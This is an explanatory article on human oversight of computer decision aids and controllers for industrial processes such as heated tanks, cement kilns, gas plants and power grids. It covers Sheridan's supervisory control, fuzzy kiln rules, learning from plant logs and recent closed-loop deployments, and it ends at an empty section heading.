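# Human oversight of decision aids for processes that cannot be fully modelled

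## Control loops, decision aids and what a model can leave out

Human oversight of decision aids is a topic in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and in control engineering, the study of how to keep a changing system where someone wants it. It concerns plants, machines and natural systems, such as chemical reactors, power grids, cement kilns and aircraft, that people run with advice from a computer. Engineers call such a system the *controlled process* and the person who runs or supervises it the *operator*. A *decision aid* is a computer system that informs or advises an operator who still makes the decision. For many of these processes, nobody can write down everything that governs them or exactly what counts as running them well. Those gaps are the usual reason for keeping an operator, but whether they are a good reason depends a great deal on the kind of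 gap.

The standard picture of the arrangement comes from *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), which builds up a series of diagrams one box at a time. An imaginary plant, small enough to calculate by hand, makes the diagrams easier to follow.

### A heated tank

A tank holds 1,000 litres of water. Every minute, 50 litres of cold water flow in and 50 litres of warm water flow out, while a steam coil heats the water in the tank. The target temperature is 60 °C.

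At first, an operator works alone, reading a thermometer and turning the steam valve. The control loop is the cycle in which each reading prompts an action, which changes the temperature and so the next reading. Sheridan's account includes the operator's mental model, which is the operator's own idea of how the process behaves, such as expecting the temperature to climb for about an hour and then level off after the valve is opened a little.

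The operator can also be given a decision aid, which uses a computer model of the tank to predict, for example, that the temperature will settle at 51 °C with the valve 40 per cent open. The aid cannot move the valve. A second person could fill the same role, and Sheridan compares the aid to a coach who shouts advice from beside the track. He also allows for the operator and the aid to receive different information. The operator may hear a pump knocking that no sensor picks up, and the aid may use a flow meter that the operator's panel does not show. When the operator rejects the advice, either may therefore have evidence that the other lacks. *Joint performance*, how well the two do together, is what matters to the factory, and it can differ from how well either does alone. It can be harmed by *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of any, despite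 contrary evidence.

Sheridan's next diagram omits the aid and puts a computer between the operator and the process. The operator types in 60 °C, and an automatic controller compares that figure with the thermometer reading every second and moves the valve itself. There are now two loops, a fast one between controller and tank and a slow one between operator and controller. This is *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for automatic controllers, monitors them and intervenes when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary.

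Sheridan and Hennessy give the term a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes its own control loop, acting on fresh measurements with only blanket permission from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data into a display or expand a short command into detailed actions, without any feedback along the way. The operator may not be able to tell which is happening, because everything passes through the same computer. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

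Finally, the operator can have both the controller and the aid. Sheridan likens the controller to a production or command staff and the aid to a research staff. Each may contain a model of the tank. The controller can use its model to estimate quantities that are hard to measure (engineers call such a model an observer), while the aid uses its model to answer questions.

In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor of such a system has five tasks. The supervisor plans, for example by deciding that the tank must be warm by six o'clock; instructs the computer by typing in the target; monitors what happens and makes small adjustments to the target; intervenes if something goes wrong; and learns from the episode. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. After intervening, the supervisor returns to instructing, and uses what was learned to improve planning over much longer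 periods. An intervention that rejects or replaces what the aid or controller proposes is an *override*. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the emergency systems in extreme conditions without waiting for an override, and operators did the follow-up and handled milder faults entirely themselves.

### In, on and over the loop

The ordinary use of "human in the loop" does little to show how much control the person has. Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, applies the phrase to guiding a system, correcting its errors and making its final decisions, which are very different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether a decision would still be made without the person. If not, the person is *in the loop*, because a person must approve or carry out each action. If the system continues by default while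 someone monitors it and can stop or change what it does, that person is *on the loop*.

*Over the loop* is a less settled phrase. It describes a person who sets goals and limits and reviews overall results rather than single actions. Serco's company glossary, *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, uses it for this kind of strategic oversight. Baum and Laux instead count reviewing logs afterwards and setting limits in advance as slower forms of being on the loop. They treat setting a limit as supervision only if someone can revise it in light of how the running system behaves; a limit the designer fixes permanently is part of the design.

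The same person can hold several of these positions at once, so asking whether a human is in the loop is only useful if the question specifies a decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can only adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. In the tank example, an operator with only a decision aid is in the loop for every turn of the valve. With an automatic controller, the operator is still in the loop for the target temperature but only on the loop for the valve.

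An older scale grades these arrangements in ten levels. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At the next few levels the computer lists options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, which puts the person in the loop. At level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time, which puts the person on the loop. At higher levels the computer acts first and the requirement to report weakens, until at level 10 it decides everything and can ignore the person. Later versions grade information gathering, analysis, choice of action and execution separately, since a system can automate each to a different degree.

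The scale is useful for labelling who may do what, but it is doubtful as a forecast. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions do not match what people observe there.

### Process model and objective function

A *process model* is a representation that predicts how the process responds to actions and disturbances. In symbols it is a rule

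$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t)$

where $x_t$ is the state of the process at time $t$, $u_t$ is the action, and $d_t$ is the disturbance, meaning anything that acts on the process without the operator's choosing it. A second rule, $y_t = g(x_t)$, gives what the instruments show of that state. For the tank, in steps of one minute, a serviceable model is

$T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.05(d_t - T_t) + 4.5u_t$

Here $T$ is the water temperature, $d$ is the temperature of the inflow, and $u$ is the valve opening from 0 to 1. The 0.05 is the share of the water that the inflow replaces each minute, and 4.5 is the number of degrees per minute that the coil adds when the valve is fully open. With the inflow at 15 °C, the temperature settles at $15 + 90u$. The model therefore predicts 60 °C with the valve half open and 105 °C with it fully open, but the second figure is wrong because the water would boil first.

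An *objective function* is a rule that gives every possible result one score, and so fixes all trade-offs between goals. If the factory cares about temperature and about steam, one candidate is

$J = -(T - 60)^2 - \lambda S$

where $S$ is the valve opening in per cent and $\lambda$ is the price of steam in terms of temperature error. Each extra per cent of opening adds 0.9 °C, so the score is highest at $T = 60 - \lambda/1.8$. Set $\lambda$ to 1.8 and the best temperature is 59 °C. Set it to 9 and the best temperature is 55 °C. The plant and its physics are the same in both cases.

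Engineers can use control theory to work out the best action, or one close to it, if they have equations for the process, a numerical objective and a list of the available means. Sheridan and Hennessy present this as the formal ideal and give three reasons why human supervisory control falls short of it: nobody ever fully understands the real process, there are usually as many objective functions as there are people, and humans are limited in speed, power and precision. Sheridan is blunter and calls talk of optimal control with real people and real processes "mostly nonsense". That is too strong for the fast inner loop, where he himself treats the methods as well documented, but much fairer for the level at which someone has to choose the target.

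### What a model can leave out

Sometimes the function $f$ is wrong or unknown. The tank equation fails at boiling point, but that is easy to fix. Large systems are harder, because people can understand each part well and still be unable to predict what the parts will do together. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), a study of how to divide decisions between people and machines, treats this as the core of what makes a process complex.

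A model can also have the right form but lack a measurement. Suppose mineral scale builds up on the coil, and the coil now adds 4.0 degrees per minute instead of 4.5. With the valve half open, the tank now settles at 55 °C. No instrument shows the scale, and although an observer might infer it from the low temperature, a clean coil with the inflow at 10 °C also gives 55 °C. Without a sensor on the inflow, nobody can tell from that steady reading whether to clean the coil or wait for warmer water. An operator who opens the valve by another tenth and waits will see a rise of 8 °C with a scaled coil and 9 °C with a clean one, a difference just about large enough to tell them apart if nothing else changes.

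Unforeseen disturbances are a separate problem. Adaptive controllers re-estimate their own settings while running, and could track the slow decline from 4.5 to 4.0. However, Kaliardos and Hansman point out that such a controller adjusts only the parameters its designer chose, using only the inputs its designer provided. If the tank's outlet blocks, water spills over the rim, but the equation has no variable for the water level, and the thermometer may still read 60 °C.

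A model may also be complete but too slow to use. Chess has complete rules, and Kaliardos and Hansman put the number of options at about $10^{120}$. In Sheridan's laboratory, Leon Charny tried ways of dividing this kind of search between people and a program. Participants looked for the best route across a grid in which brighter cells gave a higher reward. They could not reliably find it by eye. They also did poorly when they picked a few points and a program joined them by always taking the next step with the highest reward. Results were much better when the program calculated the best path between the chosen points exactly, since the participants' choices had already ruled out most of the grid.

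Sheridan admits that this problem was extremely simple for a computer, so the experiment illustrates a division of labour but does not show that anyone needed it. Computing has become far cheaper since 1984, which raises the limit but does not remove it. A plant with ten valves, each with ten positions, has ten billion possible settings at every step.

### What an objective can leave out

Even a perfect model of the tank would not give a value for $\lambda$. The objective may also omit goals that nobody has stated. For example, the night operator might open the valve slowly because the pipes bang and wake the neighbours, though no manual mentions this. Kaliardos and Hansman observe that people can often judge a result easily when they see it, even though they could not have described it beforehand.

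Trade-offs can remain open even when every goal is written down. In their example, a vehicle guidance system is instructed to minimise fuel and time. This could mean using the least fuel for a given travel time, taking the least time for a given amount of fuel, or minimising a weighted sum of the two. These problems have different answers, and the instruction does not specify which one to solve. A pilot would probably choose a reasonable travel time based on a sense of what the passengers and the airline want.

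Asking people for their weights is of limited help. Sheridan reports that operators have a sense of better and worse for situations they have thought about, but find it very hard to respond to a rapid series of hypothetical ones, especially when these are presented as lotteries. He calls many of the theoretically rigorous techniques for measuring preferences "empirical disasters". One alternative is *satisficing*, which means searching for a result that is good enough instead of one that maximizes an objective function.

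The factory's accountant and chemist may also disagree about $\lambda$, with the accountant wanting 9 and the chemist 1.8. Sheridan lists the boss, the co-worker and the regulations among the things an operator has to reconcile with his own wishes. Holding the tank at 57 °C would be a compromise, but neither the accountant nor the chemist chose it, and no measurement of the tank could show that it was correct.

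### Processes with and without explicit rules

Kaliardos and Hansman mainly distinguish decision processes by how the decision is reached, whatever its subject. A process is *structured* if someone can reduce it to well-defined rules, and *unstructured* if nobody can. Their test is whether the process could be written as a traditional computer algorithm. The tank's controller passes this test, and so does an emergency checklist, even when a pilot carries it out. A coin flip also passes, because how it produces a result is clear. An experienced operator's feeling that the tank sounds wrong fails the test. Many real systems are *semi-structured*, meaning they combine the two kinds. For example, a pilot may use judgement to set goals for an autopilot that follows rules.

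A designer who structures a process decides in advance how the system will handle future cases. If the designer leaves part of it unstructured, whoever or whatever is operating the system at the time makes those decisions. Nobody can then guarantee beforehand that the decisions will be optimal, because optimising requires explicit rules. In a shorter paper under the same title, Kaliardos and Hansman suggest that unstructured parts tend to lose some efficiency in normal conditions but gain flexibility in abnormal ones. They base this on aircraft cockpits, which they assume are well designed because they evolved over a long time, and offer no measurements.

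A neural network, a program that gets its numerical settings from training on examples, is hard to place in this distinction. It runs on machine code, so every step follows a rule, but nobody wrote those rules as a way of making decisions. The programmer specified how the network should adjust to the examples, and training produced its behaviour. Kaliardos and Hansman therefore class it as unstructured, and their test excludes algorithms that organise themselves.

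This nearly settles the matter by definition. Once training stops, a network is explicit enough that anyone with its parameters and enough patience could work through it by hand. But it has no rule at the level of the task that an engineer could read, compare with what she knows about steam coils, and reject. It seems more useful to ask whether a machine can carry out the process and whether a person can state and check the grounds for its decisions. A thermostat meets both conditions. A large network meets the first but mostly fails the second, and an operator's hunch meets neither.

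Kaliardos and Hansman allow for this to some extent, since they regard the label as a judgement for the analyst. They illustrate the difference with a network that learns addition from examples and gives 4.03 as the sum of 2 and 2. Some of their other remarks are out of date, since networks in 1999 did not yet excel at recognising faces or speech, but better performance does not provide a rule that anyone can read.

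### Not yet modelled, or beyond modelling

Kaliardos and Hansman themselves soften the phrase "cannot be reduced to rules". They say that analysts often discover structure later, so systems tend to become more automated from one generation of design to the next. On that reading, an unstructured process is one that nobody has modelled yet. But they illustrate the idea by assuming, "for the time being", that every process consists of well-defined but undiscovered parts, and they do not try to prove this assumption.

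The gaps in the tank model are of different kinds. The scale on the coil is unmodelled only until somebody fits a sensor or runs a test. The instruments cannot distinguish between the two explanations of a steady 55 °C, and a faster computer will not help. Engineers can always add to their list of possible disturbances, but they have no test that tells them the list is complete. There is no value of $\lambda$ to discover until the accountant and the chemist agree. Anyone who defends the human operator on the ground that the process cannot be modelled should say which gap they mean, because a defence based on the scale holds only until somebody buys a sensor.

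Accurate prediction of past data does not make a model complete either. Suppose an operator has held a tank at exactly 60 °C for a year by opening the valve further whenever the inflow ran cold, and nobody recorded the inflow temperature. The log then shows 60 °C at every valve position. A program that fits a curve to this log will reproduce every past reading, but it will also wrongly predict that the tank stays at 60 °C if the valve closes. The operator's adjustments offset the changes in inflow temperature, so the log does not show the valve's effect.

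Sheridan reports an experiment that shows a milder form of the same problem. Frank Laritz, a master's student, studied a box of resistors with two adjustable inputs, two outputs and eight possible faults. After watching how the box behaved when one resistor at a time failed completely, he wrote rules for diagnosing the fault and turned them into a program. The program was right in all nine test cases of that kind (eight faults and one healthy box). With two faults at once, it was right in 18 cases out of 28, even though naming either fault counted as correct. With partial faults, it was right in 4 out of 8.

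One person and a toy circuit are weak evidence, and on a simpler circuit the rules of the most successful of five participants handled double and partial faults without a mistake. But both sets of rules had scored perfectly on the single, complete faults they were derived from, and nobody could have told from those scores which set would fail.

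## Building an aid from operators' rules and plant data

Laritz wrote his fault-finding rules without any equations for the circuit. Cement engineers had done the same for a much larger process a few years earlier, after equations had proved inadequate.

A cement kiln is a steel tube, typically about 60 metres long and 4 metres across, that slopes slightly and turns once or twice a minute. Limestone, clay and sand go in at the upper end, which operators call the back end, and take three to four hours to slide down to a flame at the lower end. Near the flame, in the burning zone, the mixture bakes at more than 1,400 °C into lumps of clinker, which a mill later grinds into cement. A fan draws the hot gases up the tube. The operator can change the fuel, fan speed, rotation speed and feed of raw material, but each change affects several measurements, often after a delay.

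Attempts to control kilns by computer began in the mid-1960s and combined mathematical models with control theory for many variables. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990), a patent belonging to the Danish equipment maker F. L. Smidth, calls the results "rather disappointing" and says that none of these systems reached the market. F. L. Smidth sold a rival product, so its engineers had an interest in criticising these systems. But *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) gives a similar account of rotary kilns in general. It reports that engineers learned a good deal about delays and interactions from models of heat flow and chemical reactions, but that very few of the models were used outside simulation, mainly because nobody could make them accurate enough.

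Kiln operators worked from experience, some of which was already in print. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, reproduces part of a 1972 textbook by Peray and Waddell that sets out numbered cases for kiln operators. In case 11, the burning zone and back-end temperature are fine but the oxygen in the exhaust gas is low, so the operator should cut the fuel slightly. In case 14, all three are fine and the operator does nothing, though Peray and Waddell add "do not get overconfident". Holmblad and Østergaard (the latter is also an inventor on the patent) put rules of this kind into a computer at F. L. Smidth. They took the idea from Assilian and Mamdani, who had controlled a steam engine with rules. The first trials at a cement plant took place in 1978, and the company sold the system from 1980.

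### Turning "slightly low" into a number

Operators become worried gradually as the oxygen reading changes, whereas a program with a hard threshold would switch abruptly at one value. *Fuzzy control* avoids the abrupt switch with *membership functions*, which take a measurement and return a number between 0 and 1 for how well a word describes it. In an example from the patent, an oxygen content of 1.21 per cent is LOW to degree 0.42, OK to degree 0.99 and HIGH to degree 0.

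These numbers are degrees of membership, not probabilities. Sheridan explains that membership concerns how well a word describes a given state of the world, while probability concerns which state is true. Here the oxygen is known to be at 1.21 per cent, and the three degrees add up to more than 1.

Conditions combine by two simple conventions:

$\mu_{A \text{ AND } B} = \min(\mu_A, \mu_B)$

$\mu_{A \text{ OR } B} = \max(\mu_A, \mu_B)$

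where $\mu$ is the degree to which a condition holds. An AND is as true as its weakest part, and an OR is as true as its strongest.

The patent's example has one input, oxygen, and three rules. The controller makes a medium cut in the coal feed if oxygen is low, leaves the feed alone if oxygen is OK, and makes a medium increase if it is high. The normal oxygen value is 1.6 per cent, and no single change may exceed 0.5 tonnes an hour. The controller represents each action as a hump-shaped curve over the range of possible changes, shrinks each curve according to how far its rule applies, and picks the point that divides the total area in half. At 1.21 per cent oxygen, it cuts the feed by 0.105 tonnes an hour.

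A real kiln decision involves more than oxygen. Suppose the oxygen reading is the same, the burning-zone temperature is OK to degree 0.8, and the back-end temperature is LOW to degree 0.6 and OK to degree 0.5. The cases are from the textbook, but these degrees and the sizes of the fuel changes below are invented. Each case joins three conditions with AND, so its strength is the smallest of the three degrees.

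| Case | Burning zone | Oxygen | Back end | Strength | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OK, 0.8 | low, 0.42 | low, 0.6 | 0.42 | increase |
| 11 | OK, 0.8 | low, 0.42 | OK, 0.5 | 0.42 | decrease slightly |
| 13 | OK, 0.8 | OK, 0.99 | low, 0.6 | 0.6 | increase |
| 14 | OK, 0.8 | OK, 0.99 | OK, 0.5 | 0.5 | no change |

Cases 10 and 13 both lead to more fuel, so the strength of "increase" is the larger of 0.42 and 0.6. Let "increase" mean 0.2 tonnes an hour and "decrease slightly" mean 0.1. A weighted average, which is a common shortcut for the method with the humps, then gives

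$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.42 \times (-0.1) + 0.5 \times 0}{0.6 + 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 0.05$

The coal feed therefore rises by about 0.05 tonnes an hour, although the three oxygen rules alone would have cut it by 0.105. Cases 10 and 13 also speed up the fan, which brings in more air and carries heat towards the cold back end. The extra fuel keeps the burning zone hot enough. The patent's simpler example assumes a constant air flow, so only burning less coal can restore the oxygen in that example.

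Someone still has to draw the curves and decide how much "slightly" is. Using the minimum is also a convention, and it can give odd results. If the back end became much colder, raising its degree of LOW from 0.6 to 1, the strength of case 10 would stay at 0.42 because oxygen would still be the weakest condition.

Rules that serve different goals can conflict too. F. L. Smidth's second-generation controller, as Jantzen describes it, handles this by ranking the goals. Each goal has a deviation $e$ between −1 and 1, where 0 means fully met, and the controller multiplies the actions for every lower-ranked goal by $1 - |e|$. If the deviation is 0.3 for stability and 0.5 for clinker quality, a fuel-saving action ranked below both is reduced to 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent of its full size. People at the plant have to supply the ranking, and Jantzen notes that they may disagree about what better performance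 is, because it depends on factors such as the local price of fuel.

Strictly, the kiln system is a supervisory controller rather than a decision aid, because it changes the set-points (the target values of the lower-level controllers) itself. The operator chooses between manual and automatic control, depending on which seems likely to work better at the time. The same method could be used in a decision aid. The program could display "raise coal by 0.05 tonnes an hour" next to the four cases the figure is based on, and the operator would decide whether to make the change. Operators could check the reasoning because the rules use their own vocabulary.

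### Rules from limited experience

Laritz tested rules on faults that the people who wrote them had never seen. His five participants set a box's two inputs to any value between 10 and 100, switched faults on and off, and watched its two outputs without knowing what was inside. Any one of four resistors could fail completely. Each participant wrote rules and drew a membership function for every word in them, and Laritz turned each set into a program using the minimum and maximum conventions. He ran the programs on 13 cases, only five of which the participants had met while learning.

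The table compares two of their results with those for Laritz's own rules on the more complex circuit. The scores are for a program that selects the fault with the highest degree of truth. JR was the most successful of the five participants and DM the least.

| Rules by | Conditions met while learning | Two complete faults | One partial fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR, simple circuit | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
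| DM, simple circuit | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Laritz, complex circuit | 9 of 9 | 18 of 28 | 4 of 8 |

JR needed only five rules. When input A was high and input B was low, the sign of the difference between the outputs separated fault 1 from fault 2. When A was low and B was high, it separated fault 3 from fault 4. If both inputs were high and the outputs were nearly equal, the box was healthy. Sheridan calls JR's result "rather impressive", which is fair for so few rules.

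The test was easier than it looks, though. Four faults make six possible pairs, and Laritz tried only four of those pairs. He left out 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. These are the only pairs that JR's rules distinguish by a single difference at a single setting, so they were presumably the hardest. On the complex circuit he tried all 28 pairs.

The score also depends on how the program reads the rules. DM's rules scored 6 out of 13 when the program took the highest degree of truth, but 11 when it counted how often each fault's degree passed 0.5, although DM's knowledge of the circuit was the same in both cases. Laritz could not improve the score of his own rules this way. Counting left the score for partial faults at 4 out of 8, and a third method, which added up the degrees of truth, lowered it to 1.

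Some of the program's mistakes on the complex circuit would be dangerous in a plant. When resistors 4 and 5 had both failed, the program identified resistor 7 as the fault, whichever method it used. When 5 and 7 had both failed, two of the methods reported no fault.

Sheridan's explanation is that an expert who has never experienced such failures cannot write good rules for them. That is plausible, but the scores would look the same if two outputs carried too little information to separate eight faults in combination. Laritz later tried to refine the rules and gained little, which fits either explanation. Since a perfect score on familiar faults does not show how the rules will perform on unfamiliar ones, a designer who relies on operators' rules should record which situations the operators had in mind, so that somebody can take over in others.

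F. L. Smidth later extended its kiln controllers to cover start-up. The early controllers ran kilns only in fairly steady operation, after people had brought production up to 70 to 100 per cent of normal. Ostergaard and Gadeberg put automatic operation at 85 to 90 per cent of the time, but this is the manufacturer's own figure and gives little indication of how hard the remaining hours were. The existing rules did not cover start-up, which carries a considerable risk of damage to the kiln. The patent adds separate rules and references for start-up, which made the program about 50 per cent longer and let the controller take over at 30 to 35 per cent of normal load.

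### Copying what operators did

Engineers can also skip the interviews and learn from the plant's records. The most direct way is imitation. The log supplies pairs of instrument readings $y_t$ and operator actions $u_t$, and a program adjusts a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives an action for any set of readings, until

$\sum_t (u_t - \pi(y_t))^2$

is as small as possible. This requires neither a process model nor an objective function, which makes it attractive for the processes in question here. It does require good operators, a log that contains whatever they were reacting to, and a future that resembles the past.

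The heated tank shows how each of these can fail. An operator may hear the pump knocking and close the valve, but no sensor records the knock. The log records only that the valve closed at an ordinary temperature, so the program will either ignore the episode or attribute it to some reading that happened to change at the same moment. Two operators may also respond differently to cold inflow, one by opening the valve wide at once and the other by waiting. The formula above rewards the average, so the program learns to open the valve halfway, which neither of them would do.

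Small errors can also add up. If the program lets the tank drift to 52 °C, it may have no example to copy, because the operator never let that happen. Logs from good operators make this worse, in a sense, because they contain few emergencies and few recoveries.

A log also lacks the reasons that Peray and Waddell's kiln textbook gives beside every action. In case 10, the operator speeds up the fan to warm the back end and to provide oxygen for the extra fuel. An engineer who later installs a different fan can use those reasons to work out whether the advice still holds. Ten thousand logged fan speeds show what operators usually did, but an engineer would have to guess why.

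### Predicting the process

An aid can instead fit $\hat{f}$, an estimate of the process model, to past data and use it to search for a good action. It tries out sequences of actions on $\hat{f}$, picks the sequence whose predicted results score best on an objective function, recommends or carries out the first step, and repeats the search when new readings arrive. Engineers call this model predictive control. Unlike imitation, it can recommend actions that no operator took.

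This approach requires $\hat{f}$ to predict the effects of actions correctly. A model can predict the log accurately without doing this, as the example of the tank that an operator held at 60 °C for a year showed. The standard remedy is to change the inputs deliberately and observe the results, but in a working plant this wastes product and may be unsafe. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) adds that raw materials vary too much for anyone to repeat a run under the same conditions, and compares its controller's advice with logged production batches instead.

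Missing measurements harm a model as much as missing variation does. In *A Neuro-Fuzzy Controller for Rotary Cement Kilns*, Fallahpour, Fatehi and colleagues (2008) fitted a model to data from the Saveh cement works in Iran and used it to design a controller. They regard the burning-zone temperature as one of the most important factors for clinker quality, but they had no data on it and used the back-end temperature instead. They then tested the controller on the same model. The simulated kiln followed its temperature targets, but this test could not reveal errors in the model because the model was used in place of the kiln.

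Even a good laboratory may return results too slowly to guide control of a process. At the Finnish pulp mill that Järvensivu and colleagues studied, staff sampled the burnt lime every eight hours and waited about two hours for the result. The control system therefore used continuous measurements, such as excess oxygen and the temperatures at the two ends of the kiln. A newer solution is a soft sensor, a program that estimates a slow or missing measurement from faster ones. International Cement Review's *Fuller and Imubit launch AI process control solution* (2026) describes a product of this type for free lime (a measure of how completely the clinker has baked), cement fineness and the oxygen at the kiln inlet. A soft sensor is built from past laboratory results, so its estimates are most reliable when the plant behaves as it did when those samples were taken.

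Many recent products combine data with physics. Global Cement (2026) reports that Mathis Ricker of the equipment maker KHD showed a 2026 conference a model of the power consumption of a roller press, a machine that crushes material between two rollers. The physical part followed rapid variation better, the data-driven part followed the trend better, and combining them cut the modelling error from 3.47 to 0.38 per cent. Power consumption is easy to meter, but the temperature inside a burning zone is not, so checking a model of that temperature against real data would leave the result in doubt.

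The Finnish mill combined sources differently, using each where it was strongest. Its system used relationships from large amounts of plant data to handle planned changes in the production rate. Rule-based controllers corrected for disturbances that nobody could measure, and a separate module made larger changes when the kiln approached its limits. The system checked every new set-point against an acceptable range before sending it to the plant.

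Building such an aid depends on the quality of the plant's records. *AI and the cement industry* (International Cement Review, 2026) summarises a United Nations Industrial Development Organization report in which data quality is the most commonly cited barrier to AI in cement plants. The article suggests that the deeper problem may be how companies manage their data. Most producers already collect plenty of it, but different departments keep it in different formats, and much of the infrastructure exists to satisfy regulators. Records that are adequate for an emissions report may not show what an operator did at a particular time.

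### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to increase

$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$

which is the expected total of the rewards $r_t$, with later ones counting for less when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent needs no operator to copy and can discover strategies that nobody has used.

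In practice, reinforcement learning tends to need the process model and objective function that were missing, even though it appears to suit a process without equations. An agent does many foolish things early in training, and no plant manager will allow that on a live kiln, so the agent usually practises on a simulator, which is a process model. The reward is an objective function. If the tank's reward is the score $J$ from earlier with $\lambda$ set to 9, the agent will learn to hold the water at 55 °C, however strongly the chemist objects. If the reward depends only on temperature and steam, a tank that is overflowing at the right temperature gets the full reward.

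A simulator's gaps can also be worse for an agent than for a person. An agent tries a huge number of actions and keeps whatever scores well, so if the simulator makes some actions look better than they are, the agent will tend to find them in training. The tank equation gives a water temperature of 105 °C with the valve fully open. An agent rewarded for very hot water would learn to open the valve fully, and the water in a real tank would boil.

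An aid trained on a narrow set of examples can sometimes still handle new situations. Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained an agent to run a small standard test grid for a simulated week by switching connections. They trained it on a single, carefully chosen scenario, and it then succeeded in 965 out of 1,000 others. Those scenarios had different patterns of generation and demand, but generation and demand also vary within the training week. Laritz's test, by contrast, used double faults, which were combinations of a kind that had never occurred in training. So the number of examples may matter less than whether they include every kind of change that the aid will meet.

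### What plants and grids allowed in 2025 and 2026

Suppliers call a system *open loop* if it recommends actions to an operator and *closed loop* if it sends set-points directly to the plant. Open loop roughly corresponds to keeping the operator in the loop, and closed loop to putting the operator on the loop or over it. The same software often comes in both forms, as KHD's optimiser and AI Pyro do. Mining Weekly's *AI driven solution targets pyro process optimisation* (2026) describes AI Pyro as forecasting kiln temperatures and gases 15 to 30 minutes ahead. AI Pyro looks for stable, high-performing conditions in the plant's own history, so it shares some of the weakness of imitation, because a plant that has never run well has few such conditions to find.

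GridOptions, a tool used at the transmission company TenneT, has the narrowest permissions of the recent deployments. It checks for overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators a set of plans to relieve them, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). The operators choose a plan and carry out every action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone considers giving it more freedom.

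*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes GridOptions as a combination of dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem step by step, and rules of thumb from the field. Although GridOptions is called AI-based, it does not seem to have learned its plans from logs. It is more like Charny's grid experiment than an agent that learns by trial. Unlike most of the processes here, a grid has well-understood physics, so searching through calculated plans is a realistic option.

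Cement companies have gone further. Software from the Berlin firm alcemy predicts cement quality before laboratory results arrive, so plants can adjust their mill settings continuously. According to company figures in International Cement Review's *alcemy shifts AI strategy towards autonomous cement production* (2026), 45 cement plants use alcemy's technology, and more than a third of its cement customers let the optimisation software run in closed loop. Its chief executive, Leopold Spenner, expects that people will eventually clean the data and set the boundaries while the software chooses the set-points, which would put them over the loop.

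Kilns have closed-loop systems as well. In a 2024 case reported by the University of Cambridge, software from the spinout company Carbon Re ran on top of an existing ABB kiln optimiser at the Mokra cement plant in Czechia, and an index of fuel costs fell by 4.1 per cent in the first month of continuous operation. The plant's team checked the results by running the software for one month and switching it off for another. This is better than trusting a single good month, though fuel and raw materials can differ between the two months.

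The agents with the most direct authority are at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in October 2025 that several reinforcement learning agents directly control acid gas removal there. No operator approves their individual actions. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

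Yokogawa initially reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. Fewer interventions could mean that the process needed less correction or that operators had become less inclined to correct it, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

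*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses how Lademann and colleagues moved a reinforcement learning agent from simulation to a real factory energy system. They tuned the simulator with real measurements and let the agent act every three minutes. They also restricted it to set-points in fixed steps, which made operation steadier but left less room for optimisation. The agent ran stably on the real system, but it was difficult to compare with the older rule-based controller because the real experiments began from different states.

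In cement, gas and factory energy, engineers limited learned controllers with safeguards that did not depend on training, such as fixed steps, set boundaries or an older safety system. These safeguards help with dangers that someone has anticipated. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* (2025) warns that an AI on the grid could act erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that is poorly represented in its training data.

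RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of its operators had AI. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to interpret and respond to their unexpected moves. Simulated operators may adapt less well than real ones. But if the effect is real, it leaves another gap in what any aid can learn from logs, because the logs date from when neighbouring operators behaved differently.

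## Decision aids without a fixed objective function

Most methods for building a decision aid require someone to settle the trade-offs in advance, as an objective function, a reward or a ranking of goals. Sheridan thought that real operators could seldom, if ever, supply a precise objective function. He was more interested in aids that let operators work out what they want while looking at what the plant can do.

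### Whether consistent choices imply an objective function

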